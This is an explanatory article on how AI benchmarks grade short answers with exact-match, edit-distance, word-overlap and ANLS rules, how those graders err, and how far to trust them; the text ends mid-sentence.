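# Lenient string-matching graders in AI benchmarks: how they work, how they err, and how far to trust them

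## How benchmarks grade short answers by comparing strings

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks ask for a short answer, such as a name, date or number, and store one or more correct answers with each question. The stored text is the reference answer, and the text the system writes is the response. When there are thousands of questions, researchers often use a string grader, a program that decides whether a response is right by comparing the characters or words of the two texts, but not their meanings.

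Srivastava and Memon (2024) reviewed 52 question-answering datasets in *Towards Robust Evaluation* and found that the most common measures in the short-answer datasets were exact match and F1, which both compare strings. Exact match accepts a response only if it equals a reference answer, usually after both texts are tidied. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. A grader is lenient if it accepts responses that differ from the reference answer, and graders can be lenient in different ways and to different degrees.

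### From response to score

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, discuss a question from NQ-Open, a benchmark that draws on real Google searches: what was the city of Beijing previously known as? The reference answer is "Peking". Suppose a system replies, "Older English books spell the name Pekin. ANSWER: Pekin." This reply is invented, but the grading steps that follow are the usual ones.

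A program first has to find the answer inside the response. Inspect's *Standard Scorers*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes one grader that extracts whatever follows the word "ANSWER:" and another that searches for a pattern the tester chooses. If the pattern is absent, the grader returns "incorrect" and records a bad format as the reason. Under Inspect's *Scoring Policy*, such a response stays in the denominator, so a response that gives the old name without the marker gets the same zero as one that answers "Toronto". Testers can make grading less strict, as in a set-up shown in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, the documentation of another widely used tool. It grades every response twice, once strictly, by looking for a number after the words "The answer is", and once flexibly, by comparing the whole response while ignoring capitalization.

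The grader then cleans up the text, a step papers call normalisation. It usually lower-cases both strings and removes punctuation and articles, which leaves "pekin" and "peking". Some benchmarks remove more. For example, the grading program in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a test of how language models handle sentence structure, also removes hidden characters and stock openings such as "Answer:".

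Then a comparison rule produces a score. Exact match gives "pekin" a 0. A rule based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two strings, finds one missing letter out of six and gives a similarity of 0.83. The grader accepts a response if its score is at or above a similarity threshold, so it would accept "pekin" at a threshold of 0.8 but reject it at 0.9. Facts about Beijing don't determine which threshold to use. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to grading tools that the company is now retiring, uses 0.9 in an example that tolerates misspelled personal names. Some benchmarks keep the similarity score as partial credit and use the threshold only to set poor matches to zero.

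Finally, the program averages the marks. If a tester has asked the system the same question several times, lm-evaluation-harness reduces the repeats to one mark before averaging, by default keeping only the first. The Beijing question adds 1, 0.83 or 0 to the total, depending on choices that readers cannot see from the published percentage.

### Four families of rule

Exact match accepts a response that equals a reference answer. Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, and accepts the response if the count is small relative to the strings' length. Substring search accepts any response that contains the reference answer. Word overlap gives credit for the words that the response and reference share, regardless of order.

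That order runs only roughly from strict to lenient because each rule allows a different kind of difference, as four invented responses to the Beijing question show. The scores below assume that text is lower-cased and punctuation is removed.

| Response | Truly correct? | Exact match | Edit-distance similarity | Contains "peking"? | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pekin | yes | no | 0.83 | no | 0 |
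| It was once called Peking. | yes | no | 0.24 | yes | 0.33 |
| Nanking | no | no | 0.57 | no | 0 |
| Jicheng | yes | no | 0.29 | no | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, edit distance accepts the old spelling, but it also accepts Nanking, which is another city, and rejects a correct sentence because it has nineteen extra characters. Substring search rejects the old spelling and accepts the sentence. Every rule rejects "Jicheng", which Kamalloo and colleagues call a credible answer missing from the benchmark's list. Any edit-distance threshold loose enough to accept it would also accept Nanking.

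Some benchmarks try a strict comparison first and then more lenient ones. The program in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* checks for an exact match, then allows for differences such as inflected verb forms. If an answer still doesn't match, the program compares sentence embeddings instead of strings. These are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent meaning.

### Measuring the grader against a human reader

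A grader can fail in two directions. A false accept is a wrong response that the grader marks right, and a false reject is a right response that it marks wrong. To count them, someone has to read a sample of responses and decide which are truly correct. Here are invented counts for 100 responses:

| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader marks right | 54 | 8 (false accepts) | 62 |
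| Grader marks wrong | 6 (false rejects) | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted responses that deserve it, here 54 out of 62, or 0.87. Recall is the share of right responses that the grader accepts, 54 out of 60, or 0.90. False accepts lower precision and false rejects lower recall. (The F1 score of the word-overlap rule combines a precision and a recall too, but those count words within a single answer.)

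Grader and reader agree on 86 of the 100 responses. Some of that agreement would arise even if the grader handed out its 62 acceptances at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.86. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is the probability that both say "right" plus the probability that both say "wrong", so 0.62 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.40 = 0.524. Kappa is then 0.336 / 0.476, or about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By the convention in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, values above 0.8 are strong and values above 0.6 moderate.

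Human readers do not reach a kappa of 1 either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of people over 1,994 items. Kamalloo and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, which gave 0.73 on a closely related measure. Most of their disputes concerned questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or had answers that change with time. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, by contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that three readers each agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. The "truly right" column is therefore more reliable for some benchmarks than for others, and a grader with a kappa of 0.71 might be poor on trivia but about as good as a second person on less clear-cut questions.

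Kappa is known to be low when nearly all responses are right, even if agreement is high. Suppose that 95 of 100 responses are right and the grader makes three false accepts and three false rejects. Agreement rises to 94%, but kappa drops to 0.37, because two markers who both say "right" nearly all the time would agree on most responses by chance. *CLEV* (2025), which found this problem on TriviaQA, calls such values misleadingly low. That seems only partly fair, because the grader in this example caught just two of the five wrong responses, which the 94% conceals. It is safer to report the four counts of true and false accepts and rejects.

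### Why graders became lenient

Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer. In *SanSi* (2026), a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, regraded a set of answers and marked as correct all 9,144 that matched the reference exactly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model saw the reference answers and was unlikely to mark an identical string wrong. Neither grader would detect a mistake in the reference itself. Still, exact match errs mostly by rejecting correct answers.

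Kamalloo and colleagues compared exact match with human judgement on twelve systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-Open. InstructGPT, an early chat-style language model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement when given no example questions first. DPR, an older system that copies short phrases from Wikipedia, scored only 13 points higher by human judgement than by exact match. InstructGPT's tendency to write long statements probably accounts for much of the difference. Exact match failed to pair "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" with "B. R. Ambedkar", "s-block" with "s block", and "1995" with a full sentence about Michael Jordan returning to the NBA in 1995.

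Numbers and abbreviations cause similar failures. OpenAI warns that a strict check will under-reward a model that submits "1" where the reference has "1.0", or that abbreviates the name of a state. It suggests a text-similarity grader instead, and Microsoft also recommends one where exact match is too strict. Clean-up can fix only some of these cases. When Inspect compares numbers, it strips currency signs and thousands separators but leaves the percent sign, because "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6. A response of "60%" therefore fails against a reference of 60 unless the benchmark lists both forms.

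Edit distance entered question answering as a way to give partial credit for misread text. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of 31,791 questions about text in photographs, such as shop signs and price labels. A system had to find the text that answered the question and read it with recognition software that sometimes confused characters. Under the usual accuracy measure, a system that picked the right sign but misread a few letters would score 0, the same as one that picked the wrong sign. The paper's measure, Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS), gives the near-miss a score between 0.5 and 1. An answer with half or more of its characters wrong gets 0, on the assumption that the system chose the wrong text. This is a sensible guess for answers copied off a sign, but it is much less reliable when two different plausible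 names share most of their letters.

The other way to stop rejecting good answers is to store more reference answers for each question. Biten and colleagues could collect just one per question because the answers appear in the photographs, while a rival dataset has ten. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) found that F1 tracked human judgement better as the number of reference answers grew. But people have to write the extra references, and they have to think of less obvious answers such as Jicheng.

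### The case for string graders

String graders remain in use for good reasons. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists speed, low cost, objectivity, reproducibility and ease of debugging as strengths of grading by code, and brittleness to valid variations as a weakness. Once the program is written, grading another answer costs almost nothing, whereas human marking is slow and expensive, and a model judge (a language model that decides whether a response is correct) needs computation for every verdict.

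String matching is cheap, so benchmarks can include more questions. Anthropic advises developers to prefer many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few graded by hand. A larger test reduces random error. If a system gets half its answers right, the standard error is five percentage points on a test of 100 questions and one point on a test of 2,500. But a larger test doesn't reduce errors that always lean the same way, such as those from a grader that rejects every answer with a unit attached.

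A string grader also gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. Model judges are nearly as consistent. When *SanSi* regraded 500 pairs under a reworded instruction, the decision between correct and not correct stayed the same for 98.0% of them. However, a string grader's consistency is guaranteed only for one program with one set of options. Two laboratories that both report "exact match" may treat capitals and punctuation differently.

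String matching is also easy to inspect. The substring grader in Inspect only lower-cases both texts and checks whether one occurs in the other. Anthropic's examples of exact match and phrase search are one line of code each. Anyone who doubts a grade can repeat the comparison by hand and see exactly why the answer passed or failed, which nobody can do with a language model's judgement.

String matching often grades well on suitable questions. *PEDANTS* (2024) found that exact match and token F1 agreed well with human readers on two short-answer benchmarks, NQ-Open and HotpotQA, but less well on harder sets with longer answers. On the short-answer benchmarks they could beat more expensive methods. Prometheus 2, a language model trained for grading, frequently marked "No." wrong when the reference answer was "No". The good agreement on NQ-Open seems to conflict with the 59 points that InstructGPT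 lost on the same benchmark. The most likely explanation is that agreement depends on the responses as much as on the questions, and a two-word response leaves little room for a string-matching error.

### When an answer bears on safety

An answer is safety-relevant when someone uses its grade to judge whether a system refuses harmful requests, tells the truth, knows the limits of its knowledge, or has a worrying capability, such as breaking into computers. The subject of the question can be harmless. The Beijing question is trivia in a quiz, but it becomes safety-relevant when a tester includes it in a set that measures how often a system confidently states falsehoods.

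The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance lists assessing cyber misuse risk as one reason to run automated tests, and suggests using string matching to find refusal phrases in transcripts when there are too many to read. It also tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and warns that deciding to automate can push them towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

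Whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm depends on the test. In a test of truthfulness, a false accept hides a falsehood. In a test of hacking skill, a false accept makes the system look more dangerous than it is, but a false reject is more worrying because it can make a real capability look absent.

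## When two answers count as the same

A grader should accept "Pekin" for "Peking" only if the two names are the same answer. The 2022 paper *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* calls this answer equivalence, and defines it to mean that a response can replace the reference answer if it keeps all the relevant information without adding anything misleading or too much unnecessary detail. A response that improves on the reference, for instance by dropping something irrelevant, also gets full credit.

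Whether two answers count as the same can depend on which one is the reference. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, give the example of a question that asks where the Eiffel Tower is. If the reference answer is "France", "Europe" is wrong because it leaves out the country. But if the reference is "Europe", "France" should pass because it leaves nothing out. Edit distance and token F1 give the same score whichever string is the reference, so neither can treat the two cases differently.

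Equivalence also depends on the question. When the question is what year the Second World War ended, Li and colleagues accept "1945" for the reference "Sep 2, 1945". When the question is when Joe Biden became president, *PEDANTS*, a later version of the same work, rejects "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021". Each response is one of the three words in its reference, so both get a token F1 of 0.5, and no threshold on that score could accept one and reject the other. The date of asking can also matter, since "4 months ago" means "February 2022" only in June 2022.

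Such cases are uncommon on some benchmarks. *Tomayto, Tomahto* trained a language model to predict whether people would judge two answers equivalent. The model was right 89.3% of the time from the two answers alone and 90.7% of the time with the question included.

### How people rated real answers

To see how people apply the definition, the same researchers used SQuAD, a benchmark in which each question is answered in a Wikipedia passage. They took answers from several question-answering systems, removed those that exactly matched a reference, and showed raters each remaining answer with its question, passage and reference.

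Raters first said whether the system's answer was completely different from the reference answer. If it wasn't, they said whether it would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. An answer that passed both steps counted as equivalent. If an answer failed the second step, raters also recorded whether the problem was an omission or an addition. An earlier, shorter question asked whether one answer could be used in place of the other. It confused people, so the final wording spelled out the definition and avoided the word "equivalent".

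The study collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs of answers. Raters found 55% of the pairs equivalent, although none matched exactly. Most pairs got a single rating. Raters were unanimous on over 88% of the roughly 2,500 pairs that got more than one, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84. People can evidently apply the definition consistently, at least to short English answers copied from a passage they have in front of them. Free-form responses are harder to rate because they may include a middle name or an exact date that isn't in the passage, which the rater then has to look up.

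*Tomayto, Tomahto* reports that raters judged answers equivalent in almost all cases where token F1 was above zero. If so, the differences between scores above zero mean very little, and an answer with 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3. But "almost all" is probably too strong. Elsewhere the paper describes only a sizeable portion of answers at each level above zero as equivalent, and a rule that accepts every answer scoring 0.2 or higher agreed with the raters on only 82 to 85% of pairs.

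F1 still doesn't measure degrees of correctness. It gives 0.8 both to "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" and to "O notation" for "Big O notation", because each response drops one word of three. The first response is equivalent to the full answer when the question asks which teachers are retiring, but the second isn't, because "Big O notation" is a specific term in computer science.

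### Partly right answers

The raters had to answer yes or no, but many responses are partly right. These responses fall into at least six kinds. Some of the examples below come from Li and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Kind | Question | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too general | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | France | Europe |
| Too specific | What device did Theodore Maiman build in 1960? | laser | gas laser |
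| One item of several | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2015 |
| Right plus a wrong addition | Protective coloring is common in what insect family? | beetle | beetle and formicidae |
| Hedged between two candidates | What was Beijing previously known as? | Peking | Peking or Nanking |
| Right entity, wrong detail | Who said that he had seen the promised land? | Martin Luther King | Martin Luther King in "I had a dream" |

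The definition of equivalence settles the Eiffel Tower case, but it gives no general rule for deciding which information is important or how much extra detail is too much. Quiz organizers have had to make these decisions for decades, with players complaining about unfair rulings.

Li and colleagues therefore borrowed their marking rules. The main source was NAQT, a company that writes questions for American school and college quiz tournaments. They also used a casebook of rulings from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and the rules of EfficientQA, a competition for question-answering systems. They dropped the contest rules on pronunciation, the order of names and foreign-language answers. Seven rules remained, which *PEDANTS* keeps:

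| Rule | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Widely known aliases count | "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew" | "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for "DMV" |
| 2. Numbers and dates must be exact unless the question allows an approximation | "1945" for "Sep 2, 1945", if asked for the year | "18 feet" for "16-20 feet" |
| 3. Less detail is fine if the essentials are there | "Alexander Fleming" for "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" | "The Late Show" for "The Late Late Show with James Corden" |
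| 4. More detail is fine if it contradicts nothing | "August 3, 2009" for "2009" | "beetle and formicidae" for "beetle" |
| 5. Shared words don't make answers equivalent | "Solar energy from sun" for "Solar radiation from sun" | "group B" for "group A" |
| 6. Irrelevant or inaccurate information is wrong | | "formation of the Premier League" for "first Super Bowl" |
| 7. Correct answers missing from the list count | "2022" for "2015, 2017" | |

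Rule 3 rejects "Europe", but people disagree about how much detail is essential. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked for a fiber-optic instrument that a surgeon might use to look inside you. The contestant said "endoscope", a broader term than the reference answer, "laparoscope". The show ruled the response wrong but later reversed the ruling. *PEDANTS* is stricter. On a question about what flattened a man's hand, it rejects "a rock" for "a boulder" because a rock can be any size. Either answer would probably satisfy someone who wanted to know what had happened to the hand.

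In a live contest, the moderator can ask a player to be more specific. NAQT's *Gameplay Rules* (2025) allow this when a player names England as the main target of the Blitz and the answer is London. But benchmarks usually have to grade the response as given.

An answer can safely add detail to the reference only if the detail is true. NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) reject "gas laser" for "laser" if any clue is untrue of gas lasers, as a clue about Maiman's device would be, because it used a ruby. By contrast, rule 4 accepts an exact date where the reference has only the year.

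When a question has several answers, NAQT either gives points for each correct item or requires the full list, depending on the question. A stored string such as "2015, 2017" doesn't show which rule a grader should apply. Li and colleagues accept "2022" here, which suggests that they treat the years as alternatives. In that case "2015" alone would pass, but it would fail if the question required every championship.

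The contests disagree about how to judge a correct answer with a wrong addition. Formicidae are ants, so rule 4 rejects the answer that names them alongside beetles. Questions Unlimited, another quiz organiser, also rejects the whole answer if any part of it is wrong. But NAQT judges only the first part, so it would accept "beetle and formicidae" and reject "formicidae and beetle". NAQT's rule suits a buzzer contest because it stops players gaining from a string of guesses, but it suits a benchmark less well, because a person who got "beetle and formicidae" from an AI system would come away with a false belief about ants.

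They differ in the same way on hedged answers. TREC's *Judging Guidelines*, from a long-running series of text-search evaluations, give no credit for a list of possible answers. NAQT would take the first name, so if the answer is Peking, it would accept "Peking or Nanking" but not "Nanking or Peking". The seven rules don't mention hedging, though rule 6 would presumably reject both. An answer containing "or" isn't always a hedge. In the SQuAD study, raters approved of "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was only "HIV/AIDS", because the addition was informative.

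The response about Martin Luther King comes from *Jeopardy!*, which first accepted it and then reversed its ruling because the quoted words are from a different speech. NAQT might well have accepted the response, since it ignores anything after a complete answer unless the addition makes that answer more specific.

Written rules reduce such disputes but don't end them. In *PEDANTS*, two hired annotators marked each of 6,626 answers using the seven rules. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.75, lower than the 0.84 on SQuAD. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the *PEDANTS* answers came from a wider range of benchmarks and from systems that write more freely.

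### The argument behind lenient grading

A lenient string grader applies none of these rules directly. It measures how closely two strings resemble each other, and its use rests on a short argument:

1. The reference answer is correct.
2. A response that closely resembles the reference answer means the same.
3. Therefore, a response that closely resembles the reference answer is correct.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Exact match also depends on the first premise, that the reference is correct, and sometimes it isn't. A *Jeopardy!* clue asked which capital the anarchist Peter Kropotkin had written about in a nineteenth-century entry. The reference was "Moscow", but a panel later accepted "Saint Petersburg", which was Russia's capital until 1918. A lenient grader makes the effect of a wrong reference slightly worse, because it also credits responses that resemble the wrong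 answer.

The second premise distinguishes lenient grading, and it is false as a general claim about language. "Photon" and "proton" differ by one letter in six, which gives them an edit-distance similarity of 0.83, the same as "Peking" and "Pekin". Any threshold that accepts the old spelling "Pekin" for "Peking" therefore also accepts "photon" for "proton".

Word overlap has the same problem. One SQuAD question asks what people believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The response "P is not equal to NP" is a different claim and so the wrong answer, yet *Tomayto, Tomahto* reports a word-overlap score (F1) of 0.84 for it.

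Answers that mean the same can also look nothing alike. "0.5–1.4 m" and "50–140 cm" describe the same rise in sea level, and "He never graduated from the university" answers a yes-or-no question as well as "no" does. Both pairs have an F1 of 0. Marking a dissimilar response wrong relies on the further assumption that equivalent answers resemble each other. The argument itself doesn't need that assumption, since it only concerns responses that resemble the reference answer.

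NAQT uses a more careful version of the second premise. For an online game in which players type their answers, NAQT's *Answer-Judging Guidelines* generally allow one typing error per word, unless the error suggests a plausible wrong answer of the same general kind. "Phrotons" is one letter away from "photons", but it fails because the player may have meant protons. Numbers must always be exact. When a question asks for a character, a typing error that produces some other real name fails even if nobody in the book has that name.

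So the premise becomes that a response means the same as the reference if it resembles the reference and doesn't resemble a plausible wrong answer. This is much easier to defend, but a grader that has only the reference cannot check whether a response resembles a wrong answer. NAQT prepares a list of likely correct and incorrect answers before each game, and a person reviews every response that isn't on it. Benchmark authors could store likely wrong answers in the same way, though each question would take more work.

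### If confusable answers are rare

Defenders of lenient grading can reasonably reply that a grader only has to handle the responses that systems actually give, not every possible string. If no system answers "proton" to the question about photons, the resemblance between the two words causes no grading errors. The second premise therefore only has to hold for the responses being graded.

The SQuAD ratings partly support this. The systems in that study copied phrases out of a passage, so an answer that shared words with the reference had often come from the same sentence. Raters accepted most such answers. Word overlap was a decent guide to meaning in that study, though anyone can invent pairs of answers where it fails.

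On other benchmarks, the obvious wrong answer is easily confused with the right one. ROPES tests reasoning about cause and effect, often by asking the system to choose between two things. When Li and colleagues collected a language model's answers to it, the mistakes included confusing planet A with planet B, Wednesday with Thursday, and "turn on" with "turn off". The threshold also mattered. The grader disagreed with human readers on 51 of 1,688 answers at a token F1 threshold of 0.5, and on 303 at a threshold of 0.3. Lenient matching can therefore be reliable at one setting and unreliable at another on the same responses, and the researchers could tell which only because people had marked the answers.

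The kind of mistakes a system makes also matters. NAQT forgives typing errors because people make them, and the ANLS score allows for misread letters for a similar reason. Language models seldom misspell common words. When a model's response is one letter away from the reference, it may be an alternative spelling like "Pekin", but it is probably more likely to be a different word than a spelling mistake.

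The share of inexact answers that are equivalent to a reference also varies from one system to another. Among SQuAD answers that matched no reference exactly, raters judged 40% of BiDAF's equivalent to a reference, compared with 66% of XLNet's and 67% of Luke's. BiDAF was the weakest of the three systems. Testers who had checked a grader only on BiDAF's answers would need to check it again on Luke's.

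## Edit distance and the similarity threshold

An edit-distance grader measures how closely an answer resembles the reference by counting the fewest character changes that would turn one into the other. That count has only one correct value, but the grader's designer chooses how to convert it into a similarity score and what score to accept, and either choice can change whether an answer passes.

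### Counting the changes

The usual measure of edit distance is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Vladimir Levenshtein described it in a 1966 paper on codes that correct errors in transmitted messages.

There are endless ways to edit one string into another, so a program cannot try them all. It solves the problem for short beginnings of the two strings and builds up from there, a method that programmers call dynamic programming. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of one string and the first $j$ characters of the other. Then

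$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The first line deletes a character and the second inserts one. The third keeps a character that matches or substitutes one that doesn't. For "Iran" and "Iraq", the program fills in this table:

| | (nothing) | I | r | a | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
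| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| n | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The top row counts the insertions needed to build "Iraq" from nothing, one per letter. The 0 where the two a's meet means that the first three letters of both words match. The program fills the last cell with the smallest of three totals. Coming from above or from the left gives 1 + 1 = 2 edits, while coming diagonally gives 0 + 1 = 1, because "n" and "q" differ. The distance is therefore 1.

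### Two ways to score similarity

One changed letter matters more in a four-letter name than in a forty-letter title, so graders usually adjust the distance for length. Koc (2025), in *Tiny QA Benchmark++*, a small set of easy questions for catching faults while software is in development, divides by the length of the longer string:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

For "Iran" and "Iraq" this is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

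RapidFuzz, a popular Python library for comparing strings, offers another score. As Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*, state the formula, it doubles the number of matching characters, $M$, and divides by the two lengths added together:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

RapidFuzz multiplies the result by 100, but a scale from 0 to 1 makes comparison easier. "Iran" and "Iraq" share three characters, so the ratio is 6/8, again 0.75.

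The two scores differ when one string is longer than the other. "Hypothyroidism" has 14 letters and "hyperthyroidism" has 15. One substitution and one insertion turn the first into the second, which gives a similarity of 1 − 2/15, or 0.87. Thirteen letters match, so the ratio is 26/29, or 0.90. The ratio is never lower than the similarity because it in effect divides by the average length of the two strings, while the similarity divides by the longer length.

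The choice of formula can change a grade. "Pekin" scores 0.83 against "Peking" by the first formula and 0.91 by the ratio, so a grader with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the old spelling under the first and accept it under the second. Readers therefore need both the threshold and the formula to judge how lenient a benchmark is.

### ANLS and misread signs

ANLS is the partial-credit score that Biten and colleagues devised for text in photographs. For $N$ questions, with $o_i$ the response to question $i$ and $a_{ij}$ its reference answers, the formula is

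$$\text{ANLS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j s(a_{ij},o_i),\qquad s=\begin{cases}1-NL & \text{if } NL<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } NL\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

$NL$ is the edit distance scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts.

The cut-off of 0.5 is based on the guess that an answer with a lower similarity score was read from the wrong sign. Biten, Tito and their co-authors explain this most clearly in *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), a report on a contest that used the benchmark. The guess is reasonable for photographs, because two signs in the same street seldom differ by just one letter.

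Even there, a useless answer can earn partial credit. One sample question in the benchmark asks for the price of bananas, and the answer is $11.98. A system that found the right label but misread the price as $11.93 would score 0.83. The measure is meant to reward finding the right label, but the price would still be wrong.

In the contest, ANLS may also have given credit to wrong answers. Each photograph in the first task came with a list of 100 possible answers, including the correct one and some wrong ones chosen because they resembled it. The winning system, VTA, took all its answers from these lists. It matched the reference exactly on 43.5% of questions but had an ANLS of 0.506, so about seven points of its score came from entries that differed from the reference. Some of these may have been harmless variants, such as "New York" for "To New York", which scores 0.73, or differences in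 capitals. Others may have been wrong answers that resembled the reference.

Partial credit also changed the order of the systems. In the contest's third task, which supplied no list, VTA won by ANLS with 0.282 against 0.256 for a system called QAQ, but QAQ was ahead by exact match, with 19.2% to VTA's 18.1%. QAQ almost always answered in one word, and on questions with two-word answers it scored only 0.11, against VTA's 0.29. Which system was better depends on whether a partial answer, such as half of a shop's name, is of any use.

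### When the system writes its own answer

Generative language models compose their answers instead of copying text extracted by optical character recognition. Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) extended ANLS to these models as ANLS*, arguing that generated text can contain typing errors, which deserve a milder penalty than a completely wrong answer. ANLS* can grade lists and records as well as single strings. It matches the parts of the response to the parts of the reference, adds up their similarities and divides by the number of parts, including missing and extra ones, so a list missing one of its two items scores 0.5, and a record with two correct fields and one invented field scores 0.67. When a document contains no answer, a system gets credit only for returning nothing.

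Peer and colleagues designed ANLS* to leave existing ANLS scores unchanged, but the printed formulas give different scores when the similarity is exactly at the 0.5 cut-off. For example, "Bombay" differs from "Mumbai" in three letters out of six, so their similarity is 0.5. Biten and colleagues' ANLS formula gives this answer a score of 0, while the ANLS* formula gives it 0.5.

A bigger problem is that ANLS* keeps the cut-off even where the original reason for it doesn't apply. Peer and colleagues themselves list some of the odd results. The number 0.199999999 scores 0 against 0.2, because the measure compares digits as text. The correct date written as "31. Dec 2023" scores 0.58 against "31.12.2023", while the wrong date "31.12.2024" would score 0.90. Averaging over a record makes such errors harder to see. Suppose an invoice has a date and a total of 1,250.00, and the system returns the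 right date but a total of 1,350.00. The total scores 0.875 and the whole record scores 0.94.

An invented example shows why the reasoning fails. Suppose a system that reads signs answers 1,000 questions. In 100 answers it picks the right sign but misreads a letter or two, and in 200 it picks the wrong sign. Only two of those wrong signs have text similar to the right one's. Misreadings therefore make up 100 of the 102 near misses, so when a grader accepts a near miss, it is nearly always accepting the kind of error it was meant to accept.

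Now suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions from memory. It gives an unusual but acceptable spelling 10 times and a wrong fact 200 times. Because it confuses related names, dates and compounds, 30 of the wrong facts fall within a letter or two of the reference. Only 10 of its 40 near misses deserve credit. The grader and the threshold are the same in both cases, but most of the small differences now come from wrong facts. Real proportions will vary with the benchmark and the model, and the distances alone don't show what they are.

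Edit distance does not measure how far apart two numbers are. An answer of 1915 for 1914 earns partial credit because three of its four digits match, not because the years are close. "1899" scores only 0.25 against "1900", though it is one year off, while "1014" scores 0.75 against "1914", though it is 900 years off.

ANLS is still used for questions of this kind. *ViInfographicVQA* (Van-Dinh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) adopted it for 20,409 questions about Vietnamese infographics because it tolerates minor differences in the text. Some of the questions require counting, adding or working out a percentage, so the answer may be a number that doesn't appear in the picture. A system that computes 125 instead of 124 has made an arithmetic mistake, but ANLS still gives it 0.67. Whole numbers of one or two digits don't have this problem, because a single wrong digit lowers the similarity to 0.5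 or less.

### Pairs that no threshold separates

No threshold can lie above the score of every wrong answer and at or below the score of every right one, as the following pairs show. All scores are for lower-cased text.

| Reference answer | Response | Correct? | 1 − distance / longer length | RapidFuzz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sodium nitrate | sodium nitrite | no | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| hypothyroidism | hyperthyroidism | no | 0.87 | 0.90 |
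| Peking | Pekin | yes | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Mount Everest | Mt Everest | yes | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 1914 | 1915 | no | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Iran | Iraq | no | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mumbai | Bombay | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New York City | NYC | yes | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 8 | eight | yes | 0 | 0 |

Rejecting "sodium nitrite", a different compound, requires a threshold above 0.93, at which every correct response in the table fails. Accepting "NYC" requires a threshold of 0.23 or lower by the first formula, at which every wrong response passes. Moving the threshold between these values only exchanges one kind of error for the other. At 0.8, the first formula accepts "Pekin" but also the wrong compound and the opposite thyroid disorder, and it rejects "Mt Everest".

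Switching to the ratio helps a little because it scores Pekin and Mt Everest further above 1915 and Iraq, so a threshold of 0.8 would now accept the first pair and reject the second. But it also raises the score for hyperthyroidism, and nitrite still scores highest.

Edit distance treats all characters alike, even though some affect the meaning more than others. Changing one vowel turns "nitrate" into "nitrite", which is a different substance, while shortening "New York City" to "NYC" removes ten characters and keeps the meaning. Names with different meanings often share a stem and differ by only a few letters, especially in chemistry and medicine. Abbreviations, translations and numerals written as words change nearly all the characters but keep the meaning.

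These pairs show that no edit-distance threshold is reliable on arbitrary questions, so benchmark developers have to measure how accurate theirs is on their own benchmark. The pairs don't show how often a real grader errs.

### How length changes the rule

A fixed threshold is stricter for short answers than for long ones. Suppose the longer string has $n$ characters and one of them is wrong. The similarity is $1-1/n$, and the response passes threshold $t$ when

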